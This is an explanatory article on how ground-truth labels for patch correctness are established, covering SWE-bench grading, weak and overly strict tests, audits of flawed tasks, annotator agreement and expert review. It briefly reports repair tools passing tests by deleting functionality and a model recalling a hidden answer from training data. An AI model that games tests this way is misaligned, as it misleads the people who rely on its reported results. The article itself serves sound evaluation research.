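# Establishing ground-truth labels for whether a code patch is correct

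## What a correctness label is and what it is used for

A correctness label is a verdict on whether a patch (a change to a program's source code) does what it was supposed to do. The patches discussed here try to resolve an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. AI coding agents now produce patches faster than people can read them, so people use automatic graders to check them. A grader can be a suite of tests or a second language model that reviews the code. Benchmark scores and the rewards agents receive in training depend on graders, and some teams let a grader decide which patches enter their code.

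A correctness label records whether a patch is correct, as best anyone can determine without relying on the grader being tested. People compare the grader's verdicts with these labels to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

### A patch that passes and is wrong

Suppose a small library for sharing restaurant bills has a function `split_bill`. It takes a total in cents and a number of people, divides, rounds down, and returns the same amount for everybody. A user files this issue:

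> `split_bill(100, 3)` returns `[33, 33, 33]`. A cent has gone missing. The shares should add up to the total.

One of the library's developers repairs the function so that it hands out the leftover cents one at a time from the front of the list. A bill of 100 cents now gives `[34, 33, 33]` and a bill of 101 gives `[34, 34, 33]`. The developer also adds a test, which checks that the three shares of 100 cents sum to 100. This repair is the reference fix: the change that the project actually adopted for the issue. (Papers also call it the gold patch or the oracle patch.)

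Now somebody gives the issue and the old code to a coding agent, and keeps back both the reference fix and the new test. That makes the test a hidden test. The agent returns this:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    shares = [total // people] * people
    if total % people:      # something is left over
        shares[0] += 1
    return shares
```

With 100 cents the function returns `[34, 33, 33]`, so the hidden test passes. An older test, which checks that 90 cents split three ways gives `[30, 30, 30]`, also passes. But 101 cents leave a remainder of two, and the patch distributes only one of them, so the shares are again one cent short. The correct label for the patch is therefore "wrong", even though the grader's verdict is "pass".

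*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a similar real case from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. A repair tool called CodeStory produced a patch that skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. The patch removed the error and passed its tests, but SymPy would then also accept points that do have imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off.

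### How SWE-bench-style grading works

The SymPy task comes from SWE-bench, whose grading procedure most later work on coding agents has copied or adapted. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark's 2,294 tasks from the public history of 12 Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject) and kept merged ones that resolved an issue and edited test files. The edits to test files in each pull request became the hidden tests, and the remaining changes became the reference fix.

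Next they ran the tests in those files twice, once on the old code and once with the reference fix applied, and compared the results. Two lists come out of the comparison:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. The test on 100 cents is one. They are the evidence that a patch resolves the issue, and a task without any is useless, so Jimenez and colleagues threw such tasks out.
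- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, like the test on 90 cents. They are there to catch a patch that breaks something else.

To grade a new patch, the evaluation program resets the project to its state before the pull request, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The patch passes only if every test on both lists passes, so a patch that fixes half the problem scores the same as one that fixes nothing. A test missing from the results counts as failed.

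It's a strict rule applied to rather thin evidence. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and a single fail-to-pass test, so in a typical case one test carries the whole question of whether the issue has been resolved. The pass-to-pass side has a gap as well, because the procedure runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. When Wang and colleagues took patches that three tools had got past these tests and ran the projects' complete test suites on them, 7.8% failed. (They worked on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI had developers screen for fairness.)

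The same method now supplies training data. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that tasks are added to training collections after checking only that the old code fails the hidden tests and the reference fix passes them. This check shows that an agent can earn the reward, but not that only correct patches earn it or that all correct patches do. Some hidden tests depend on details that can't be learned from the issue.

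### Plausible patches and correct ones

Well before language models wrote patches, researchers learned to distinguish a correct patch from one that only passes the tests. Early repair tools generated many small variations of a faulty program, ran the tests on each, and reported a variation that passed. For years, their makers counted any passing patch as a repair. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that studies before the mid-2010s seldom measured success by actual correctness.

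In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the published patches of three such systems one by one. They called a patch plausible if the patched program produced correct output for every input in the test suite, then checked separately whether each plausible patch was correct.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Wrong among plausible |
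|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 95% |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 91% |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 89% |

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. The five correct patches covered two.

The table shows two separate failures. The drop from the first column of numbers to the second comes from faults in how the tests were run. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited normally, not what it output. For PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could register as a pass. The drop from plausible to correct occurred because the tests covered too little. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. If a test exposes a bug in a feature that no other test uses, removing the feature makes the suite pass.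 To demonstrate the problem, Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three defects, as many as the best of the three tools.

Their labelling method was more careful than much of the later work. They read each plausible patch in the context of its program. For each patch they judged wrong, they wrote a new test that exposed the fault, and they checked their verdicts against what the developers' own version did. They conceded that whether a patch corrects a defect is in some cases "not even well defined", but held that their own cases were clear.

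The gap has narrowed since, but it hasn't closed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran the patches of the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the old ones, far below the nine-tenths of 2015, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Some of those rejections may be unfair, since a stronger test can also be too strict.

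### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

The question "How often is the grader wrong about wrong patches?" can be read in two ways, and the answers can differ by a factor of ten.

For example, a grader given 1,000 patches might pass 810 of the 900 correct ones and 20 of the 100 wrong ones.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Correct patches | 810 | 90 | 900 |
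| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong patches that the grader passes, which here is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The wrong share among passes divides the same 20 patches by all 830 patches that passed, which gives about 2.4%.

The second figure depends on how many wrong patches arrive in the first place. Write *w* for the share of incoming patches that are wrong, *f* for the false-pass rate, and *t* for the share of correct patches that the grader passes. Then

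wrong share among passes = *wf* / (*wf* + (1 − *w*)*t*)

With *w* = 0.1, *f* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.9, this gives the 2.4%. If the same grader, with *f* and *t* unchanged, is used on patches from a weaker agent and half of them are wrong, the figure rises to 18%. If nine in ten are wrong, it rises to 67%.

Somebody deciding whether to merge whatever passes needs to know what share of passing patches are wrong, among the patches they actually receive. Somebody comparing two graders, or predicting how a grader will handle a different agent's patches, does better to start from the false-pass rate. But that rate also depends on which wrong patches the grader is given. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches at three levels of effort, and every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.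 The researchers had selected only patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The false-pass rate of those tests on this sample is therefore 100% by construction, and the reviewers faced only wrong patches that the tests had missed.

The two figures can be far apart. In the same study, Shen and colleagues put the share of wrong patches among those that passed the ordinary tests at 16.7% for the project they studied. At that share, if a reviewer accepted every correct patch and 45% of the wrong ones, about 8% of the patches it accepted would be wrong. A reader who saw only the 45% would think much less of the reviewer than one who saw only the 8%.

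Published names don't help distinguish the false-pass rate from the wrong share among passes. Shen and colleagues call the false-pass rate "false success". *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a wrong share among passes of 1.85%, but calls it a "false-positive rate", which in statistics would normally mean the false-pass rate. The figure comes from 4 wrong patches out of 216 that had passed and that differed from the reference solution. The percentages from Qi and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues are also wrong shares among passes.

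The wrong share is a more common figure than the false-pass rate because it requires labels only for patches that passed. Calculating the false-pass rate also requires knowing how many of the failed patches were actually wrong, and few people label failed patches.

A patch can also be labeled undetermined. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 distinct passing patches and labeled 26.1% wrong and 37.3% undetermined. If the other labels are accurate, between 26.1% and 63.4% of the passing patches are wrong, depending on how many of the undetermined ones are.

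### Why a grader cannot supply its own labels

If nobody had labelled the 1,000 patches in the earlier example and an evaluator took the grader's verdicts as the truth, the 830 patches that passed would count as correct and the 170 that failed as wrong. The verdicts would match the labels exactly, so both error rates would be zero, as they would be for any grader, even one that chose its verdicts at random.

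Nobody makes the mistake this directly, but a version of it occurs when the labels come from a method similar to the grader. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 82,579 candidate patches to measure how well machine-written tests accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that the labels on those patches come from running the official tests of the benchmarks that supplied the tasks. In the restaurant bill example, the official test passes the agent's patch, so the patch is labeled "correct". A machine-written test that tries 101 cents and catches the missing cent is then recorded as rejecting a correct patch. Labels made this way measure agreement with the official tests, so a grader loses marks for catching errors that those tests miss.

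Labels can also become dependent on the grader later, when people correct them. Rechecking only the patches where the grader and the label disagree saves work, but it lets labels change only in the grader's favour. A label may switch to match the grader's verdict, while a label that is wrong in the same way as the grader is never reviewed. Shen and colleagues therefore rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11, relabelling eight patches from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

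### Where labels come from instead

Labels from outside the grader have three main sources. Each settles a slightly different question.

| Source of the label | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| Expert review | Does a competent programmer who has studied the issue and the code judge that the patch resolves the issue and breaks nothing? |
| Comparison with the reference fix | Does the patched program behave the way it does with the developers' own fix? |
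| Developer acceptance | Did the people who maintain the project merge this change? |

The sources depend on one another. A reference fix is accepted as a reference because maintainers merged it, so the comparison in the second row relies on the source in the third. Reviewers also often have the reference fix open while they judge a patch.

For the agent's patch to `split_bill`, the first two sources agree, as long as someone tests it with 101 cents. Suppose a different patch charges all the leftover cents to the first person on the list, so that a bill of 101 cents is split as `[35, 33, 33]`. The shares add up to the total, which is all the user requested, and the issue doesn't specify who should pay the leftover cents, so an expert with only the issue to go by would call the patch correct. But its output differs from that of the developers' reference fix, which returns `[34, 34, 33]`. The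 maintainers might merge the patch, or they might send it back because they think it overcharges the first person.

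## Underspecified issues and tests that ask for more than the issue says

Whether the `[35, 33, 33]` patch is correct depends on what the label has to certify. People who label patches work with at least four standards, and they often don't say which one they are using:

- The patch does what the text of the issue requests.
- The patched program behaves as it does with the reference fix.
- The patch breaks nothing that worked before.
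- The project's maintainers would merge it.

A patch can fix the reported problem and still fail the hidden test, as a SWE-bench task from Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows. Django's SelectDateWidget is a form element in which a visitor picks a year, a month and a day. A user reported that a request with an enormous number in one of those fields crashed it with an overflow error. The hidden test for this task, django-16667, requires the widget to return exactly `0-0-0` for such input, but the issue doesn't specify what to return, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. A patch that returned the submitted values unchanged, as the widget already does with other invalid dates, and left the handling of valid dates alone would fix the crash but fail the test.

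| Standard | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the issue requests | Correct | The widget no longer crashes |
| Behaves like the reference fix | Wrong | The reference fix returns `0-0-0` |
| Breaks nothing else | Correct | Valid dates go through the same code as before |
| Maintainers would merge it | Unknown | They merged a different fix, and nobody has asked them about this one |

SWE-bench's tests mix these standards. The pass-to-pass tests check part of the third. The fail-to-pass tests should check the first, but the developers wrote them alongside their own fix, so they sometimes check the second. The procedure doesn't check the fourth. The first two standards give the same label when the issue's text specifies everything that matters. They can give different labels when an issue is underspecified, meaning that its text doesn't specify which behaviours a correct patch must have.

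The reference fix can also be faulty. For *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the developers' discussions of each fix. They found 30 defective reference fixes, of which 14 introduced new bugs and 16 left part of the problem unsolved. One SymPy fix solved the reported problem but made tests fail at random, and the developers had to repair it later. A patch that avoids such a bug is better than the reference fix, but anyone who labels patches by comparing them with the reference fix will call it wrong.

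### How a flaw in the task becomes a wrong label

OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, sorts flawed tasks into four kinds. The table gives an example of each kind and the error it causes when people take labels from the tests. The first two examples come from OpenAI's February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and the last two come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026).

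| Flaw | Example | Error in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests enforce a detail of the implementation | pylint-4551: the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue | Correct patches look wrong |
| An underspecified text omits a requirement that the tests check | sympy-18199: the original pull request fixed three issues, the task describes one, and the tests cover all three | Patches that do everything requested look wrong |
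| Low-coverage tests leave part of the request unchecked | A task from flipt: the tests cover only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes | Wrong patches look correct |
| A misleading text contradicts the tests | A task from webclients: the text declares that a function takes an Element, and the test hands it a Document | Patches that follow the text look wrong |

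The boundary between the first two rows is not sharp. OpenAI used to call them "narrow" and "wide" tests. When it renamed the second kind, it attributed the mismatch to the issue text instead of the test, though the mismatch was the same. An editor can fix it by adding the missing requirement to the issue text or removing it from the test.

The direction of a labeling error matters when evaluating a grader. Overly strict tests label correct patches as wrong, so a language-model reviewer that rightly accepts one appears to have made a false pass. Low-coverage tests cause the opposite error by letting wrong patches pass, as the test on 100 cents did with the agent's patch to `split_bill`.

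Overly strict tests are also harder to identify than weak ones. One wrong patch that passes is enough to prove a test weak, but a failing patch shows that a test is too strict only if the patch is correct, which someone has to judge against an informally worded issue.

### The 2024 annotation behind SWE-bench Verified

The largest attempt to find these flaws by hand produced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) reported that 93 developers with Python experience had rated 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench, with three developers rating each task separately. They didn't have to know the project beforehand, but they had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

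The task scikit-learn-14520 is an example of a bad task. A user reported that a function accepts a `copy` argument but ignores it, and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose while discussing the pull request, which an agent cannot see.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* had annotators answer two main questions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. The first is whether the issue is clear enough for a meaningful attempt by an engineer who has the code but can't ask for clarification. A 0 means that the requirements are clear, a 1 that there are gaps but a sensible reading exists, a 2 that it is unclear what a successful solution would look like, and a 3 that the request is almost impossible to understand. The annotators had to ignore external links and the discussion below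 the issue, because agents would see neither.

The second question is whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. A rating of 1 means the tests may reject some unusual solutions, 2 means they may reject "perfectly reasonable" ones, and 3 means they check for something other than what the issue is about. OpenAI treated ratings of 2 and 3 as severe on both scales.

Each task received the highest of its three annotators' ratings, so a single annotator could get it thrown out. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. It picked the 500 from the remaining 540 or so, taking as many of the time-consuming ones as it could. OpenAI said the filter was probably too strict.

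There are two things to know before relying on these ratings.

First, neither of the main questions for annotators was about weak tests. Annotators who noticed that wrong patches could pass could report it only under an open question about "other major issues". The "Verified" label is therefore much weaker evidence that the tests reject wrong patches than that they accept correct ones. It is not very surprising, then, that Yu and colleagues later found that stronger tests rejected a fifth of the passing patches.

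The second is that the annotators disagreed about most of what they flagged. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuses the ratings and keeps only tasks on which all three annotators gave the same verdict, severe or not severe. Its counts make it possible to see what the highest-rating rule did:

| Question | At least one annotator of three saw a severe flaw | All three did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the issue underspecified? | 38.3% | 3.6% (61 tasks) |
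| Do the tests reject valid solutions? | 61.1% | 18.9% (321 tasks) |

Underspecified issues are therefore either rare in SWE-bench or more than a third of it, depending on how many people must flag an issue for it to count. An informal check from about the same time gave a figure between the two. Wu and colleagues recount that the developers of Agentless, a repair tool, inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, and judged that 10.0% lacked information needed to solve them.

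The three annotators agreed on the clarity of about 65% of the issues, but nearly all of those were issues that all three found clear, and people who mostly answer "clear" will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) calculated alpha from OpenAI's published ratings and got 0.24 for the clarity of the issue (0.21 in another passage in the paper) and 0.41 for the tests. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least about 0.67 before anyone relies on the labels.

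Oliva and colleagues then tried to do better themselves. Seven software engineering researchers spent a week studying OpenAI's annotations, then seven more weeks rating 840 tasks from another collection. Two people rated each task, and the team met regularly to discuss conflicts. The work took about 882 hours. Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from just below zero to 0.39 for the tests. Agreement on tests was best in the week when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth, and worst when they reached SQLGlot, a project whose subject they didn't know well.

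People also disagree about what an issue contains, not only about whether it is enough, so lack of familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of researchers mark the passages in each of the 500 Verified issues that describe the observed behaviour, the expected behaviour, a suggested fix and so on. The median Cohen's kappa across the kinds of information was 0.57, which is usually described as moderate agreement. Like alpha, kappa corrects for chance. If two careful readers disagree about whether an issue states the expected behaviour, they are unlikely to agree on whether a patch meets it.

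Annotators can also resolve their disagreements before publication. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) applied OpenAI's guidelines to tasks in other programming languages, with two annotators per task who compared their ratings and agreed on one. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, about two thirds, while OpenAI's procedure kept about a third. The tasks and the rule for combining ratings both differed, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone.

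### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether limitations of the models explained the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

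They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the issue text didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems. All 138 had already passed the 2024 screening, in which any one of three annotators could have removed a task.

The 59.4% rate of broken tasks doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because it comes from a sample of tasks that models failed. Models fail tasks whose tests reject correct patches, so these tasks are overrepresented in it. Wang, Xu and He sorted all 500 tasks by how many of 131 agents on the public leaderboard had solved them. The issue and pull request didn't match in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

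The audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks are flawed. OpenAI didn't examine 362 of the 500, and those can't all be assumed sound. o3 usually passed their tests, which shows that the tests accept at least one patch, but a test can accept the patch that most models write and still reject a reasonable alternative. Weak tests would also mostly be found among the tasks that models pass, which OpenAI didn't audit.

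Two studies covered all 500 tasks. Wang, Xu and He counted 68 mismatched tasks (13.6%), including the 30 with defective reference fixes. Aggarwal and Hu counted 117 tasks with overly strict tests (23%). The counts differ mostly because the studies use different definitions. Wang, Xu and He attribute only one mismatch to a test that checks for exact wording or values missing from the issue, whereas Aggarwal and Hu treat any such test as flawed if a reasonable patch could fail it.

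Aggarwal and Hu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as annotators, and counted a task as too strict only if both flagged it. Together the models flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks that earlier annotators and agents had both treated as fine. The models agreed with a kappa of 0.82 on these easy cases, but 0.61 on SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Like the human annotators before them, they seem to disagree on the borderline tasks, and nobody has measured how accurate they are there.

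### Three looks at SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of larger tasks. Each issue in SWE-Bench Pro includes added requirements and interface descriptions meant to prevent underspecification. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks for review. Two reviews followed. In one, investigator agents with access to the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as roughly 30%.

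The reviews broadly agree, and the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers, or roughly 30 tasks versus 69. This disagreement is worrying for anyone building labels, because the number of tasks with low-coverage tests affects how many wrong patches will be labeled "correct".

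The two reviews were also not fully independent. The engineers first formed an opinion from the text, the tests and the reference fix, but they could read the automated analysis before they settled on a label. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks the filter selected. Because the filter relies partly on failed attempts, it has little evidence of a problem when a weak test accepts every patch, so even 9.4% may be too low.

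OpenAI also has a conflict of interest in this audit, because its own models compete on the benchmark and a failure on any task it declares broken no longer counts against them. Publishing the audit went partly against its interest, since it had to retract advice it had issued five months earlier, but the conflict remains.

An independent reviewer had examined 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks in February, with a Claude model doing much of the reading. The reviewer's main complaint was instead that some tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The reviewer also found that the added requirements often specified details that no test checked. This was one person's reading of a small sample, and the reviewer didn't estimate how often the model misread a task. But the sample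 was random, so it included tasks that models pass, which is where one would expect to find weak tests.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. One of the two lead authors, Jeff Da, had helped create the benchmark. Their count is much larger than OpenAI's, but the two don't measure the same thing. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the defect was in the grading setup, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary. Another 141 tasks, about 19% of the benchmark, had tests with an unstated requirement, and 34, just under 5%, had insufficient tests. The study recorded only one defect per task, so the counts for these two test defects may be low.

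Their records also show that automated flags can be wrong. In the last round of audits, language models flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers checked every flag, citing the line of code or text that supported or refuted it. The engineers rejected the flag in 45 tasks, and more than half of these flags concerned text that supposedly gave the solution away.

### Were the rejected patches correct?

All of these audits assess whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, but they don't show that any of the patches the tests did reject were correct. Aggarwal and Hu ran an experiment to try to determine whether any were.

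They took 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests. The patches came from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and covered 108 of the tasks with overly strict tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened each task's tests, removing only requirements that the issue leaves open. The loosened tests still had to fail on the old code and pass with both the reference fix and the patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 61% passed the loosened tests.

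Loosening a test lets more patches pass, including wrong ones. To see how much of the 61% came from this, Aggarwal and Hu required the model to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected handled the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly failed them. When the model was allowed to decline, it left the tests of all 79 tasks unchanged but loosened those of 82 of the 108 flagged tasks.

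I infer from this that a large share of the rejected patches on flagged tasks were probably acceptable answers to the issue, but that 61% overestimates that share. Aggarwal and Hu treat it as an upper bound. One loosened test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, accepts any absolute path containing "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges that had flagged them as too strict, so its agreement with the flags isn't fully independent evidence.

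### Should an agent infer the missing requirement?

Some people think the audits are too lenient toward the agents. They argue that bug reports are always incomplete, and that an agent should fail if it can't fill the gaps as developers do, by reading the surrounding code and following the project's conventions.

This is right for many requirements, and the better audits already allow for it. Aggarwal and Hu's judges classify each thing a test checks as stated in the issue, settled by convention or existing code, or open. A test that expects the usual type of exception counts as fair even if the issue never names that type. OpenAI's 2024 rubric accepted issues that had gaps but also a sensible reading, and in July 2026 its investigator agents had the repository open so that they could tell which gaps the code fills.

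The objection may still hold for individual verdicts. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the issue and the tests, so they may have called a requirement open that a brief look at the repository would have settled. But the objection doesn't apply to the clearest cases. An outsider couldn't infer the name `get_annotation` from the pylint project's conventions. In django-16667, the widget already returned other invalid dates as submitted, so an agent that follows the existing behaviour fails the tests.

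Wang, Xu and He tested the objection against the people who know a project's conventions best, its maintainers. They count an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer asked the reporter for missing information. It seems unreasonable to expect an agent to infer what a maintainer couldn't. Twelve of the 500 tasks were incomplete by this criterion, because the reporter supplied necessary details only later in the discussion. In another six, the discussion changed what the fix was supposed to do. The criterion misses many cases, though, because a maintainer who understands the problem and simply chooses to return `0-0-0` has no reason to ask the reporter for more information.

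An agent's passing a test doesn't show that the requirement could be inferred from the issue, because the agent may have made a lucky guess or memorized the answer. OpenAI reported in its February audit that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, so the answer was evidently in its training data.

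Bruno and colleagues ran three models on the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and found that agents passed more often when the report included a suggested fix. In 65 especially complete reports, removing the suggested fixes lowered the pass rate significantly, but removing the description of the expected behaviour did not. This is roughly what we would expect if the tests rewarded closeness to the developers' own solution, though a suggested fix would also make the work easier if the tests were perfectly fair.

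A more direct check is to give the text and the code to an engineer who has never seen the fix, and see whether their patch passes the hidden tests. Dan and colleagues did this for the instructions they repaired, releasing an edited instruction only after a second engineer, who knew neither the original task nor the reference fix, had implemented it and passed the tests. A pass shows that the text can be enough, but not that every correct patch would pass, since one engineer writes one patch.

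Repairing an issue's text can also change which patches count as correct. As Wu and colleagues note, adding requirements changes the task, so solving the original issue is not the same as solving the edited one. In one of the tasks Dan and colleagues repaired, from a project called vuls, two agents had reported an application's name as `Sample.app`, following a reasonable reading of the instruction, and failed because the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instruction states that the suffix must be removed. The same patch is therefore correct under the old text but wrong under the new one, and its label means little unless the record also includes which version the annotator used.

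## Expert review of individual patches

The most direct way to label a patch is to have a competent programmer read it and decide whether it is correct. The review's organiser must choose what to show the programmer and what to conceal, what question to ask, which answers to allow, and how much time to give. These choices affect which patches are mislabelled.

### What the annotator sees and answers

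Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, collected 189 patches that eight repair tools had generated for 13 Java projects, and recruited 35 professional developers with an average of 3.5 years in the industry to judge them. None of the developers had written the original code or the reference fixes, so their answers aren't evidence of whether the maintainers would have merged a patch.

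After a short tutorial, each developer worked through a list of patches in a web interface. It displayed the reference fix and the machine-generated patch, with the full source files, the failing tests and their output, and a link to the project. For each patch, the developer answered "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" to the question "Is the generated patch semantically equivalent to the correct patch?" and could add a reason. Two patches are semantically equivalent if the patched programs behave identically on every permitted input.

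This wording makes the label depend on the reference fix. A developer who follows it literally has to reject the `[35, 33, 33]` patch to `split_bill`, although that patch does everything the user requested. The question also calls the reference fix "the correct patch", which makes developers less likely to notice that the reference fix has a bug.

On 37 patches, one or more developers chose the third answer, "I don't know", and everyone else agreed on an answer, which was always "No". If the interface had forced a choice, some of the unsure developers would have voted for a wrong patch.

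The developers knew which patch came from a machine. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how such knowledge affects reviewers by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but comments credited some passages to a fictional AI tool, and the labelled passages varied between participants. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex, but the length of their eye movements, the study's measure of thoroughness, didn't change. Twenty of the 32 said the comment hadn't changed how they evaluated the code. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. That would be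 a problem in a labelling study, where the labels are supposed to be independent of the tests.

### How the 35 developers voted

Le and colleagues divided the developers into seven groups of five and gave every member of a group the same patches, so each patch received five judgments.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five developers agree | 95 | 23 | 118 |
| All who answered "Yes" or "No" agree | 132 | 23 | 155 |
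| A majority agrees | 152 | 35 | 187 |

The mean kappa over pairs of developers was 0.691. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated without the "I don't know" answers, was 0.734. The researchers considered this agreement substantial and comparable to that of well-regarded test collections for search engines. They proposed the labels as a gold set, which others can treat as the truth.

They then used the gold set to check an older habit. The makers of repair tools usually labelled patches themselves, and three research groups, each of which had built one of the tools, had already labelled all 189. (Le and one of his co-authors belonged to one of these groups.)

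| Developers' majority | Tool authors: correct | Tool authors: wrong | Tool authors: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (152) | 10 | 133 | 9 |
| Correct (35) | 33 | 2 | 0 |

The two sets of labels match for 88.8% of the patches on which a majority of developers agreed, and for 89.0% of those on which all five agreed. Both sides gave definite but different answers on 12 patches. The authors had called 10 of these correct when most developers judged them wrong, and on six of those 10, all five developers had answered "No".

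The authors accepted 10 of 152 wrong patches (6.6%) and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones (5.7%). These rates are similar, so most of the imbalance between the two counts comes from the number of wrong patches in the set, not from leniency. The errors still have a serious effect on published results. Of the 43 patches the authors had called correct, the developers rejected 10 (23%) by majority vote. Toolmakers advertise how many bugs their tools repair correctly, so this kind of error inflates the number readers care about most. The counts mix the authors' own tools with their competitors', so they can't show whether the authors favoured their own.

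The developers' majority verdict may also have been wrong in some of these cases. The developers spent longer on the patches where they disagreed with the authors, so these were probably harder to judge.

Le and colleagues later emailed 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority about a patch and asked them to look at it again, without mentioning that they had been in the minority. Eight replied, and five switched to the majority's answer. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression and one thought a small difference mattered. The third accepted a patch the majority had rejected, because it seemed to have the same intention as the reference fix. The reference fix gave a text-escaping function a new setting for forward slashes, whereas the machine-generated patch added a check of an existing setting for single quotes.

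So carelessness probably caused much of the disagreement. But nobody asked the reviewers in the majority to recheck their labels. If they made careless mistakes at a similar rate, some of the majority labels depend on mistakes too. Rechecking only the minority's labels could increase agreement but not reduce it.

### Two minutes per patch

Five judgments on each of 189 patches make 945 judgments, or 27 for each of the 35 developers. Each developer had agreed to spend up to an hour, including the tutorial, which left at most 2 minutes and 13 seconds per patch.

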